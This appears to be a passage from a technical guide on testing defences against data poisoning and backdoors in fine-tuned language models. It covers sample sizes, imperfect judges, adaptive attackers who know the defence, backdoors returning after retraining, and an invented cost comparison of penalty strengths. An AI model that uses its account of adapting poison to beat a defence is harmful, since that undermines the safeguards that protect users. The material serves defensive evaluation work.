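Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a failure. The prompts also need to be varied, because 299 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 299 different questions.

The calculation assumes the judge catches every failure. In the PATCHER study, a student labelled samples of answers by hand, and Qwen3-Max caught between 69% and 87% of those the student considered harmful. If a judge catches only 70% of failures and detects none in 299 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. Ruling out a 1% rate would take about 427 prompts with no detected failures. Using an exact string as the planted response avoids this problem because a program can check for it.

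Testing on more prompts gives a better estimate for one trained model, but training with another seed may produce a model that behaves differently. A defence that works in three runs out of three could still fail in up to 63% of runs at the same confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 successful runs, which is feasible for small adapters but rarely for large models.

Variation between runs also limits what we can conclude about the defence's effect on accuracy. In the mathematics test with half the data harmful, accuracy under the chance constraint averaged 26.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 27 points either side of that average, so the result doesn't establish an improvement on the reference model's 17%. With 5% harmful data, accuracy was 39.5%, with a standard deviation of half a point, which is a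 clear improvement.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Poison that wasn't designed to beat a defence can make the defence look better than it is, as the attacks adapted to clipping showed. The attackers should be people who did not build the defence. The developer should tell them the type and strength of the constraint, the anchor and the training settings, and give them a copy of the defence to practise on. They should use no more poison than the defence is supposed to withstand.

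The developer should judge the defence by the best attack the attackers find, not the average one. The developer should then repeat that attack with new seeds and new prompts, because the best result out of many attempts is usually partly due to luck. If the developer changes λ in response, the attackers should try again against the new value.

Two checks help show whether the attackers tried hard enough. Their attack should work at least as well against the defended model as an ordinary attack does, and it should eventually succeed as they add poison far beyond the limit. If it fails even when all the data are poisoned, either the constraint blocks nearly all learning or the test is faulty.

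Any warning signal needs the same kind of test. Lee and colleagues built a detector for harmful adapters and set it to flag about 5% of harmless ones. It flagged only 3 of the 14 adapters on which their repair had failed.

### Training again without the constraint

Later training can change the result in either direction. The PATCHER study ran 400 training steps on harmful data and 1,600 on mathematics problems, in both orders. The PATCHER model fulfilled 21.9% of harmful requests when the harmful data came first and 30.8% when it came last. A test that ends with a long stretch of clean data may therefore underestimate the danger.

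Broad misalignment can return after a KL penalty is removed, and a backdoor might too. To check for this, the developer can take the model that was trained on poisoned data with the defence, train it further on clean data without the defence, and measure attack success at intervals. A second check compares the original defended model with one trained on clean data under the same defence. The developer trains both on a few poisoned examples, and if the first model learns the trigger faster, some of the backdoor has probably survived.

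### A worked choice between two strengths

All the figures in this example are invented. A company updates a customer-support model with text from a public forum and is choosing between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Its tests gave these results:

| Invented test result | No defence | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted response, best adaptive attack | 600 of 600 | 18 of 600 | 3 of 600 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
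| Accuracy on a task far from the anchor | 58% | 51% | 22% |
| Rare true facts missed | 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

The company doesn't plan to teach the model any unfamiliar tasks, and the differences in clean accuracy are too small to matter to it, so the choice depends on the attack and the missed facts. Correcting a missed fact by hand costs $500, and a successful attack would cost $2 million. The company estimates a 4% chance that someone has poisoned the data.

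An attacker can try the trigger more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. This is 46% at λ = 0.01, where p is 3%, and 10% at λ = 0.1, where p is 0.5%.

| Expected cost of one update (invented) | No defence | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting missed facts | $10,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
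| Attack | $80,000 | $36,500 | $7,600 |
| Total | $90,000 | $66,500 | $87,600 |

The company should choose λ = 0.01. With these costs, that setting is the cheapest if the chance of poisoned data is between about 2% and 7%, and the company estimates 4%. The upper figure is uncertain because the tests found so few failures. Given that only 600 prompts were tested, it could be anywhere from 4.4% to 26%, but that whole range is above the company's estimate. The estimated damage matters more, because λ = 0.1 becomes cheaper if a successful attack would cost over about $3.5 million.
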